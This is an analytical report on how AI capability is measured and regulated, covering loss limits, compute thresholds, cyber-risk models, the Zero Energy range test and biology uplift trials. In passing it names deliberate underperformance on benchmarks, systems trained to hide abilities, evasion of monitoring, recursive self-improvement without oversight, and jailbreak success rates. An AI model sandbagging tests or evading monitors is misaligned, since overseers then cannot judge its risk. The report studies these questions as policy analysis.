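Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a system learns by trial and error to solve problems, write code and behave as its developers want. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's examples, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

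| System | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is more than a year of progress at Anthropic's old rate. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

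Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar training losses although almost three years separated them, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came from later training and reasoning. A low loss is good evidence of a strong pretrained network, but a regulator trying to rule out a danger needs evidence that the finished system is weak, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

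Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. Using 19 open-weight reasoning systems released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a system's score on the Epoch index from the pretrained network's loss and the finished system's release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight systems improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so systems at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

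If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that a gain of 20 points would take about 35 months instead of 18. Ivanov doesn't know whether it carries over, especially if developers could no longer improve their systems through pretraining. The study weakens one objection to OpenAI's data, because Ivanov measured loss on code, web text and other material, and the choice of material barely affected the result.

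Pachocki's proposal mentions "other measurements", and Kaplan treats the drawbacks as problems that a complete set of rules would have to solve. They therefore disagree more about how much else a limit would need than about whether loss could be part of it.

### When a measure becomes a target

Past data are weaker evidence about a measure once a rule depends on it. A simple formula shows why:

C = k − bL + u

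Here C is capability, L is loss, k and b are constants, and u stands for everything else that affects capability, such as reinforcement learning, better tools and more time to reason. When developers can improve both L and u, capability tends to rise as loss falls, so loss looks like a good guide to capability. A limit on loss stops L from falling but doesn't restrict u, which gives developers a reason to shift staff and computing power to improving u. Capability can then keep rising while loss stays constant.

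This can happen without anyone cheating. Ivanov's 52% comes from a period when no limit existed, and the figure would probably be higher under a limit because companies would shift their efforts. The second drawback Kaplan gives is that the shift might also be dangerous, since reinforcement learning has its own problems with making systems behave as intended. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend their time under the limit finding better ways to train. Progress could then jump when the limit rose.

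Kaplan's remaining drawback is that developers can change the loss itself by how they train the network or format the test. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a system's probabilities by 0.9 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all tokens. The system's first choice never changes, but its loss rises by up to 0.105 (−ln 0.9), enough to make a loss of 0.70 look like 0.80. In Ivanov's more extreme example, a system that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be very capable.

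An inspector with access to the network would probably notice tricks this crude. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks developers could surely find ways to raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that it would be easy to make a model do badly on a known text. A limit would therefore work better if outsiders chose the text and kept it secret.

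Developers can manipulate an index too. Epoch AI warns that they can train systems to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate some systems' capabilities. If the index were used to set a limit, developers would instead have a reason to score low. They might stop training on the benchmarks, or train their systems to fail some of the questions, and the index would then underestimate those systems. Lowering the scores to correct for past overestimates would make this error worse.

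### Comparing losses between developers

A common limit also requires numbers that are comparable across companies. Systems split text into tokens differently, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Spreading the same total error over more tokens lowers the average error per token.

Suppose two systems predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,080. One splits the passage into 1,200 tokens, for an average loss of 0.90 per token, and the other into 1,500, for an average of 0.72. A limit that prohibited average losses below 0.80 would stop only the second. Dividing the total by the number of characters would give both systems the same result. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard, and Ivanov made one to compare systems from different companies.

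The choice of text is harder to fix. Each company measured its loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, as oaoage notes. A shared text would solve this, but a company whose training data resembled that text would get a lower loss than an equally capable rival. Using several kinds of text would reduce this advantage. These problems matter little for tracking one company's progress, provided the company keeps the same text and corrects for any change in how it splits words into tokens.

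### Limits on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used a different measure, the number of calculations used in training. California's SB 53 applies to developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities". Developers can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate systems below the threshold. Both laws use the amount of computation as a first filter to decide which developers have extra duties, such as publishing safety plans or reporting incidents. Neither law prohibits training above its threshold.

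Compute suits this role because developers can calculate it before training starts and it doesn't depend on any test. Its weakness is that the same amount yields more capability every year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about 15 months.

This is already a practical problem. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude systems released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, and raises the concern that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss dangerous systems. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan said only "most", so the largest systems, such as Mythos, may have used more.

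IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, expects the lower threshold to bring more Claude systems under regulation, and also wants the rules to consider what systems can do and how fast AI is accelerating research. If the sixfold estimate continues to hold, this tenfold reduction makes up for only about 15 months of progress, so lawmakers would have to keep revising the threshold.

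Stein-Perlman would rather limit a company's compute than the capability of its systems. If developers may not build a more capable system but can continue their research, they will keep finding better algorithms, and a rival who steals those could end the pause quickly. Restricting the compute available for research would slow that discovery too. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a weak filter for individual systems, but that doesn't refute this argument, which is about a cap on a company's compute. But as algorithms improve, such a cap would also have to fall to keep the same effect.

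### Combining the measures

Kaplan's main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human oversight. None of these measures detects that directly. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to track overall capability together with systems' ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Each measure suits a different job:

| Measure | A use it suits | Main weakness as a limit |
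|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Deciding before training who must test and report | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| Pretraining loss | Planning a training run, or tracking one developer's pretraining | It ignores later training |
| Capability index | Ranking finished systems and following trends | It hides the mix of skills, and developers could hold scores down |
| Speed-up of AI research | Looking for signs of self-improvement | Estimates are imprecise and rely on companies' private data |

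A rule that combines the two measures can cover some systems that a limit on only one would miss. Suppose a developer must stop for a review if a system's loss is below 0.89 or its index score is above 140. On Kaplan's figures, the first condition applies to GPT-4.5, and the second applies to o1 and o3. A developer that responded to the limit on loss by doing more reinforcement learning would then reach the limit on the index. Averaging the two measures would be less effective, because a developer could offset a high index score by keeping the system's loss high.

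A system trained to hide its abilities could score low on the index, and if its loss were also high, it would trigger neither condition. Adding conditions also increases false alarms. If each of three measures wrongly flags 5% of harmless systems, and their errors are independent, a rule that any one of them can trigger will wrongly flag about 14%. That rate may be acceptable if a flag leads to a week of extra tests, but much less so if it forces a company to halt training for months.

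## Can a capability result serve as an estimate of risk?

Training compute, pretraining loss and index scores all describe an AI system. Lawmakers who set limits on these measures want to prevent harm, which also depends on who might misuse the system and on how well their victims defend themselves. Two systems with the same hacking ability pose different risks if one developer sells access to anyone and the other sells it only to approved security firms.

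### From capability to harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected damage from a type of attack from four factors:

H = N × F × P × D

Here H is the expected damage per year, N is the number of people or groups who try, F is how many attempts each makes in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage from a success. P covers several steps, any of which can fail. Each factor needs its own evidence:

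| Question | Factor | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries? | N | Police and intelligence reports |
| How often? | F | Incident records, and the cost and time of an attempt |
| Which steps does the system help with, and how much? | P | Capability tests, and trials with human users |
| What else can fail? | P | Past cases and expert judgement |
| What defences exist? | P, and also N if they deter people | Tests against active defenders, and surveys of real targets |
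| How large is the damage? | D | Insurance claims and records of past losses |

In an invented example, 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, for a total of 100. Each attempt has a 10% chance of getting through the step an AI system could help with, and then a 5% chance of completing the remaining steps. The expected number of successes is 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. If the system triples the first chance to 30%, the expected number rises to 1.5. If each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage rises from $1 million to $3 million a year.

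A capability test could at best reveal the tripling. Changes elsewhere in the chain can add to the system's effect or cancel part of it:

| Situation | Attempts | Helped step | Everything else | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 100 | 10% | 5% | 0.5 |
| The system triples the chance at one step | 100 | 30% | 5% | 1.5 |
| It also makes attacks cheaper, so criminals try twice as often | 200 | 30% | 5% | 3 |
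| Criminals try no more often, and defenders halve the chance at the helped step | 100 | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |

The system may also help with a step that isn't the bottleneck. Suppose a skilled person has to spend weeks following up each break-in, and the groups have enough skilled people to follow up only ten a year. Without AI help they already get ten break-ins a year. With it they get 30 but have to abandon 20, so the expected number of successes stays at 0.5.

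Correlated steps can mislead an analyst even more. Suppose ten of the 100 attempts are against poorly defended targets. At those ten, the first step always works and the later steps work half the time. At the other 90, every step fails. Averaged over all 100 targets, the two chances are still 10% and 5%. But the same ten targets account for both, so the expected number of successes is 5, ten times the 0.5 that multiplying the averages would give. Now suppose the system gets criminals through the first step at 20 of the better-defended targets. The first chance triples to 30%, but the later steps still fail at those targets, so the expected number of successes doesn't change. To avoid this mistake, the analyst has to estimate the chance of each step among the attempts that have got that far.

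The answer also depends on which measure of risk the user needs. In the original example, the expected number of successes triples, but the chance of at least one success in a year only doubles, from 39% to 78%, if attempts are independent. An insurer paying for every successful attack would care more about the expected number, while the operator of a dam that must never fail would care more about the chance of at least one.

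### The Zero Energy test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI systems before and after release. Some of its tests use cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a system has to break into without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers deliberately left a way into an earlier range, but they did not do so in Zero Energy.

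GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. As recently as April, AISI had reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first system to complete an easier range, a small and weakly defended network, and it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

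Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network is at least 78%. But because all 12 runs attacked the same network, they are closer to a single observation about hardened company networks in general, and one success in one try is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%. Another evaluator's results suggest that the choice of target matters a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and that it solved none of the elite challenges.

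Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the test conditions. They push the result in different directions:

| Condition of the test | Likely effect on success, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the safeguards against misuse | Raises it, compared with what the public could get from the system |
| Automated security controls, but no security team watching or responding | Raises it |
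| A setup error gave the systems extra access to internal systems, though no login details | Raises it |
| A small network with no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, because there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
| No internet access | Probably lowers it |
| No human guidance | Probably lowers it, because a skilled criminal could help |

Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a reasonable description of what the systems can do under test conditions, since better prompts or more time could only reveal more ability. But real attacks could succeed less often than the test attacks, because the first three conditions in the table made the task easier.

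The effect of safeguards depends on what criminals do when the system refuses. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI found that Astra declined 91.5% of hacking-related jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a system's safeguards), up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose the criminals in the invented example try one jailbreak before each attack and carry on without AI help if it fails. The system then helps with 8.5% of attacks, and the expected number of successes is 0.085 × 1.5 + 0.915 × 0.5 = 0.585, slightly more than the 0.5 expected without the system. If they try ten independent jailbreaks before each attack, at least one works 59% of the time, and the expected number rises to 1.09. In practice, the attempts may not be fully independent, and a developer may close the account long before the tenth. But such safeguards don't stop someone who has stolen a copy of the system and removed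 them.

### What the "Critical" rating means

OpenAI places a system in "Critical", its top tier of cyber capability, if the system meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI says both Astra systems reach this tier. AISI concluded that its results support the rating, and Thesis9 adds that those results bear particularly on the second condition.

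The test suits this claim well, which is about what the systems can do without safeguards. The main reservation is the extra starting access. AISI says the systems effectively began as if an attacker already had a foothold, so "from start to finish" slightly overstates what they did. The next version of the range will test starts from outside the network and starts with a foothold separately.

Neither condition covers how many people would attack, how many victims they would reach or what the damage would cost. The "Critical" rating is therefore a judgement about capability, and Zero Energy can support it without providing an estimate of expected damage. The test doesn't show whether a system could avoid detection, keep its access or do any harm once inside a live network. AISI had earlier said that its ranges had no penalties for setting off alerts, so an attack that did so could score as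 well as one that didn't.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used its knowledge of real networks to draw a more direct conclusion about risk. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, it warned that progress in AI changes the calculation of risk for all organisations. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports the NCSC's view that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest systems could compromise some proportion of British company networks, especially those that don't meet basic security standards. The NCSC didn't give the proportion, and tests on a range with one network couldn't have measured it. The NCSC also cautioned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and expected such attacks to be detectable.

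### Who attacks, and how often

Reports of real attacks provide some of the missing evidence. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers had issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. AI capability had risen steeply by then, so few criminals were using it, their attacks were failing, or nobody had recognised AI's part in them.

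Two months later the NCSC did report "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) describes how attackers combined security-testing software with cheap open systems or illegally resold access. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

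In the formula, this looks mainly like a rise in the number of attempts. Testing whether the best system can break into a hardened network gives little information about it, because the attackers didn't need that ability. A regulator who watched only the hardest capability tests might have prepared for rare, sophisticated break-ins and missed an increase in ordinary ones.

### Biology: written tests and laboratory trials

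Capability tests usually measure what a system can do by itself. If the fear is that a system could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, it is more relevant to measure what that person can do with the system. Carro and colleagues keep studies that measure this separate from capability evaluations. Such studies usually involve human subjects, and treat the system's help as an intervention, measuring its effect as researchers would measure a drug's.

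By 2025, AI systems were already getting alarming scores on written tests of biological knowledge. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a controlled study of work done at a computer, novices with access to AI systems were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

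The benefit was much less clear in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI systems as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed a core set of laboratory tasks:

| Result | With AI systems | Internet only |
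|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the second came close (p = 0.059). The group with AI systems did better on four of the five individual tasks. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If this estimate replaced the tripling in the invented example, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.5 to 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.31.

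The laboratory trial shows that an AI system's high score on a written test doesn't establish that novices will do much better at the bench with its help. Knowledge may not have been the novices' bottleneck, since laboratory work also takes manual skill, practice and the ability to notice what has gone wrong. Novices may also use the systems badly. In the computer-based study, the systems alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

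But the trial is weak evidence that the benefit is small. Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks. Even if AI help had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The systems it tested are more than a year old, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones. A regulator should treat the trial as a reason to run a larger one with current systems, not as an estimate of current risk. Even a perfect trial would measure only one factor in that risk, because studying volunteers in a laboratory doesn't show how many people want to cause an epidemic.

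### Turning benchmark scores into expected damage

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate all the factors for nine types of cyberattack. Their procedure was roughly as follows:

1. Choose a type of attacker, target and attack, and divide the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
2. Estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from intelligence reports, past cases and expert review.
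3. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much a system could help. They used Cybench and BountyBench, which both set systems practical hacking tasks.
4. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system with a given benchmark score, and how uncertain they are.
5. Draw thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and multiply them through the model. The result is a range of possible damage instead of a single number.

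The fourth step needs experts because a benchmark score does not naturally convert into a chance of success. For one of the nine attack types, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and gave new estimates. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models instructed to answer as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

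In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI systems at the time of the study increased the estimated damage. None of the four factors dominated. AI raised the number of attackers and attempts in some cases, and the chance of success or the damage in others. Whether it helped unskilled or skilled attackers more also varied. A score on a hacking benchmark would be a poor substitute for a full risk model, because the same score can imply different changes in different kinds of crime.

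The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable systems. The simulated experts were more confident than the human ones, but that is a poor reason to trust them. They gave similar probabilities but usually lower estimates of how much AI would increase the quantities.

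Uncertainty grows quickly when analysts multiply factors. Suppose each of the four factors could be off threefold in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product could be off about ninefold. If experts who overestimate one factor tend to overestimate the others, it could be off by as much as 81-fold. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and published them partly so that experts can see exactly where they disagree.

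The average damage is especially hard to estimate when a few attacks cause most of the total. Suppose that 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $100 million, for a total of about $110 million. A system that doubles the number of small attacks raises the total by 9%, while one that doubles the number of large attacks raises it by 91%. Murray and colleagues therefore consider separately whether AI lets attackers reach bigger and better-defended victims.

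*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also proposes Bayesian networks, which Murray and colleagues use to represent their attack types. In a Bayesian network, the probability at a later step can depend on the type of target or on what happened earlier. The network can therefore represent the correlation between steps that made simple multiplication fail in the invented example. But someone still has to estimate how strong these dependencies are, and benchmark scores seldom help.

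### What makes an evaluation suitable

An evaluation can be worth requiring even if it provides only part of a risk estimate. The European Union's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose systems to evaluate serious risks, and EU law requires such demands to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, propose four criteria for whether an evaluation reveals enough about a risk to be suitable. Zero Energy meets them to different degrees:

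- Realistic: the evaluation reflects real conditions. Zero Energy had many standard defences but nobody to respond to an attack.
- Sensitive: it can detect meaningful changes in performance. Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra systems, but both of those succeeded every time, so only cost and speed now distinguish them.
- Specific: it is closely tied to the risk in question. Zero Energy is specific to break-ins at company networks and would be a poor guide to online fraud.
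- Rigorous: it follows good measurement practice. AISI repeated its runs and had experts review the design, but the setup error makes the result harder to interpret.

Mougan and colleagues treat these as matters of degree and leave the required level to case-by-case judgement. They also say an evaluation must account for the path from the system to the harm. Even a suitable evaluation can be required only if no equally effective one would be less burdensome and the burden does not clearly outweigh the information gained.

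These tests can favour a less realistic evaluation. Mougan and colleagues compare three benchmarks for the risk that criminals use AI to find unknown flaws in public code. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run but points the system to the code that contains the flaw. BountyBench is closer to how security experts work but takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most cases and appears to cost the most. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with the cheapest, HonestCyberEval. A system that clearly fails even with strong hints is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. If it succeeds, that is only a weak sign of risk and a reason to run a harder test.

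Suppose a regulator has 100 systems to check, of which five are dangerous. A cheap test costs $1,000 per system and flags all five, plus 40 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 11% of the flagged systems are dangerous, so the flag is a poor estimate of risk. But if a thorough test costs $50,000 per system, using it only on the 45 flagged systems brings the total cost of both tests to $2.35 million, compared with $5 million for using it on all 100. This approach works only if the cheap test flags all five dangerous systems, including any that underperform deliberately or because of a bad prompt.

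### The case for capability tests as early warnings

Defenders of capability tests can fairly reply that better evidence about risk often arrives too late, because damage records exist only after the damage. Zero Energy produced a warning from tests that typically cost a few hundred dollars per run, although the range took five months to build. The institute's reports suggest that open systems, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, are four to six months behind the best closed ones. The NCSC therefore expects similar hacking ability to reach open systems during 2027, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC told organisations to take unnecessary equipment off the internet and apply security fixes within hours, advice that did not require an estimate of annual damage.

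The warnings are imprecise about timing. According to Geo News, the UK's AI minister said nobody had expected a system to solve Zero Energy until next year, and the rise in attacks came months after the intelligence agencies' warning. Murray and colleagues have a more serious objection to rules that rely on capability alone. If a developer adds safeguards whenever a test result exceeds a threshold, but nobody measures the risk, nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduced it or whether they were enough.

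How much this matters depends on what the safeguards cost. In the invented example, AI help raised the expected damage to $3 million a year. A safeguard that halves the damage saves $1.5 million a year. If it costs $50,000 a year, it is worthwhile even if the estimate of damage is ten times too high, so a capability test and a rough guess about the other factors are enough to justify it. If it costs $500,000 a year, the same error would make it a waste of money, so the regulator needs evidence about attackers, defences and losses before requiring it.

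## How should a report state its purpose and its simplifications?

The regulator considering a $500,000 safeguard may have little evidence besides published test reports. To decide what other evidence it needs, it has to know which question the evaluators were trying to answer and what they left out. Medicine, ecology and banking faced this problem before AI evaluators, and their rules are a useful starting point.

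### Rules in medicine, ecology and banking

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the guidance, a company first states the question of interest. It then describes the context of use, meaning what the AI system will do and what other evidence will help answer the question. It assesses the risk of relying on the system before planning and running tests. Finally, it documents the results and decides whether the system is adequate for that context of use.

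The riskier the use, the more evidence the company needs. Risk depends on the system's influence (how much the decision relies on its output rather than on other evidence) and on the consequences of a wrong decision. In one of the FDA's invented cases, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. A company wants to use an AI system to choose which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying under observation. The decision would rest on the system alone, and a mistake could be fatal, so the company needs strong evidence. In another case, a system checks images of vials to see whether they contain the right amount of a drug. A wrong amount could also harm patients, but the manufacturer tests a sample of vials separately, so the system has less influence and the risk is lower.

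AI evaluators could scale their reports in the same way. An engineer who uses a nightly score to catch faults needs only a line or two about what the score is for. If a regulator made that score the only basis for allowing a release, the developer would owe the regulator a full account.

Ecologists put purpose first partly because they had trouble understanding one another's simulations. A simulation that follows individual animals or people can have so many rules that readers can't tell what it contains, let alone rebuild it. In 2006, a group of ecologists published ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard format for describing such simulations. The first heading in the 2020 version is "purpose and patterns", where modellers state their question and list the real-world patterns the simulation must reproduce before anyone should trust its answer. For the more detailed beech forest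 model described earlier, the purpose might be to estimate how long a forest takes to recover from a storm, and the pattern might be the patchwork of old and young trees in real forests. A reader who knows this can see why the model needs wind and tree height but may not need insects.

US bank regulators paid more attention to how models are used after they are built. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency warned that even a sound model is risky if a bank misapplies it, especially outside the environment it was designed for. They expected each bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing each one's purpose, actual or expected use, and any restrictions. Recording the purpose next to the actual use makes it easy to notice when a bank is using a model for something else. The designers of a public AI benchmark can't keep such an inventory, because they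 don't know who is using the scores.

Regulators can also enforce their rules. The FDA can reject a company's evidence, and bank examiners can demand changes. AI evaluators have mostly had voluntary templates.

### What the AI templates ask for

Jo and Wilson, whose experiment showed how far an evaluator's assumptions can change the conclusions, propose a one-page Evaluation Card with four headings:

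- Meaning of capability: what a higher score should mean.
- Structure of the tasks: whether they involve distinct skills, and which.
- Sources of systematic variation: what the evaluator averaged over and what they held fixed.
- Robustness checks: whether the conclusions survive under another plausible theory of capability, and if not, why.

Under the third heading, they would report that their experiment accounted for the limited number of questions and for changes in wording. It held the output settings fixed, included no long previous conversations, and didn't let systems pick the best of several attempts. A buyer whose staff hold long conversations with a system would then know that the experiment didn't cover their case.

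*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta, is a longer template with 27 questions in five sections. The sections cover who made an evaluation and why, what it measures, what data it uses, how it works and how far to trust it. The template distinguishes four purposes. Development evaluations help engineers improve a system, so they should be fast and diagnose faults in detail. Selection evaluations help buyers choose between systems, so they need tasks like the buyer's own. Deployment evaluations help operators and regulators decide whether a system is ready, so they should look hard for rare but serious failures. Research evaluations need a sound link between the score and the ability being measured. Bordes and colleagues note that one evaluation may serve several purposes, but their design priorities often conflict.

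They also completed factsheets for three well-known benchmarks, and these contain the clearest statements of unsupported uses in any of the templates. HumanEval has 164 short Python programming problems. Its factsheet warns against using it to judge production code, because it has no tests for style, documentation or security. The factsheet for MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to 80 two-part questions, warns against using it to assess safety.

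The third template is the checklist that Bean and colleagues drew up after reviewing 445 benchmark articles. It has 27 items in eight groups, mostly about how to build a good benchmark. A few are about telling users which aspects of the ability the benchmark leaves out, why its designers chose these tasks, and what trade-offs they made. For example, multiple-choice questions are easy to mark but easy to game, and they rarely resemble real work. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with an explanation for every skipped item, so that users can judge whether the benchmark suits their needs.

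In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a broader framework for managing AI risk. Organisations that follow it document a system's intended purposes and users, the risks they can't or won't measure, and how far results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed the technology. But the purpose they document is that of the AI system, not the evaluation. A hospital could document that its chatbot is for booking appointments without recording why anyone ran a particular test on it. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on benchmark tests for language models is closer to the other templates, because evaluators who follow it define an objective before they choose a benchmark.

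| Template | Purpose | Intended user | Idealisations | Direction of bias | Unsupported uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and Wilson's card | Partly: what a higher score means | No | Yes: what the evaluator averaged or held fixed | Partly: differences between theories | No |
| Bordes and colleagues' factsheet | Yes | Partly: through the type of purpose | Partly: as known limitations | In some of the suggested wordings | In the completed examples |
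| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Partly: relevance to real applications | No | Partly: excluded aspects and trade-offs | Partly: scoring biases that turn up in an analysis of errors | No |
| NIST's 2023 framework | Yes, for the AI system | Yes, for the AI system | Partly: risks left unmeasured | No | Partly: limits on generalising |

The biggest gap is that none of them requires the evaluator to say which claim each simplification threatens. The ImageNet factsheet, for example, gives the benchmark's purposes as research and choosing between systems, and lists as a limitation that an estimated 5% of the labels are wrong. Wrong labels, like the benchmark's other flaws, matter more to a reader who wants an error rate than to one who only wants a ranking, but readers have to work this out themselves.

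### A statement for METR's time horizon

METR has already disclosed most of the simplifications behind its time horizon. METR's web page answers 11 common questions, and three of the answers begin with "No". Kwa's January 2026 note for METR lists many more limitations. But a forecaster and a manager who read all this would still have to decide which parts affect them. For the suite of 228 tasks, a short statement at the top of the page could read:

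> This measure estimates how fast AI systems are improving at self-contained software tasks, and is intended for researchers and forecasters. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled every six or seven months. The measure treats human times as exact. An error shared by all tasks would change every horizon but not the doubling time, but if only the longest tasks take humans less time than listed, the apparent speed-up in 2025 is too large. The measure also assumes that difficulty rises steadily with human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so gains in that range look too big. The tasks are tidy and can be marked by a program, so horizons are probably too long for messy work. One simple curve is fitted to tasks of all lengths, so predictions near 99% success are guesses. The measure is not suitable for ranking systems with similar horizons, deciding whether to delegate particular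 jobs, or judging other kinds of work. Horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

A statement this short has to leave out simplifications that don't undermine the main claim. For example, METR uses the geometric mean to average the times of people who completed the same task. According to Kwa's note, an ordinary average would make the times about 25% longer. If this affects all tasks about equally, it barely changes the doubling time, so it belongs in an appendix. Someone publishing a single horizon as a fact about one system would need to state it at the top.

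The direction of a bias can also depend on the claim. METR warns that its task times are probably longer than an expert would need, because the people it hires don't know the project. It also ignores failed attempts, and counting them would make the times longer still. The same horizon can therefore be too long as a measure of experts' time and too short as a measure of typical contractors' time. Suppose a system has a horizon of 4 hours. If a company's own engineers work twice as fast as METR's contractors, the horizon is only 2 hours of their time. If counting failures adds 35%, it is 5.4 hours of a typical contractor's time. Calling horizons "too long" or "too short" is useful only if the report says whose time they are being compared with.

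Evaluators should also explain what a margin of error covers. METR estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes that it calculated by resampling its results. When ErnestScribbler added the random uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by only 14%. But resampling can't reveal a systematic error in those times, which could matter far more. Readers who assume that even this wide interval covers all the uncertainty will be too confident.

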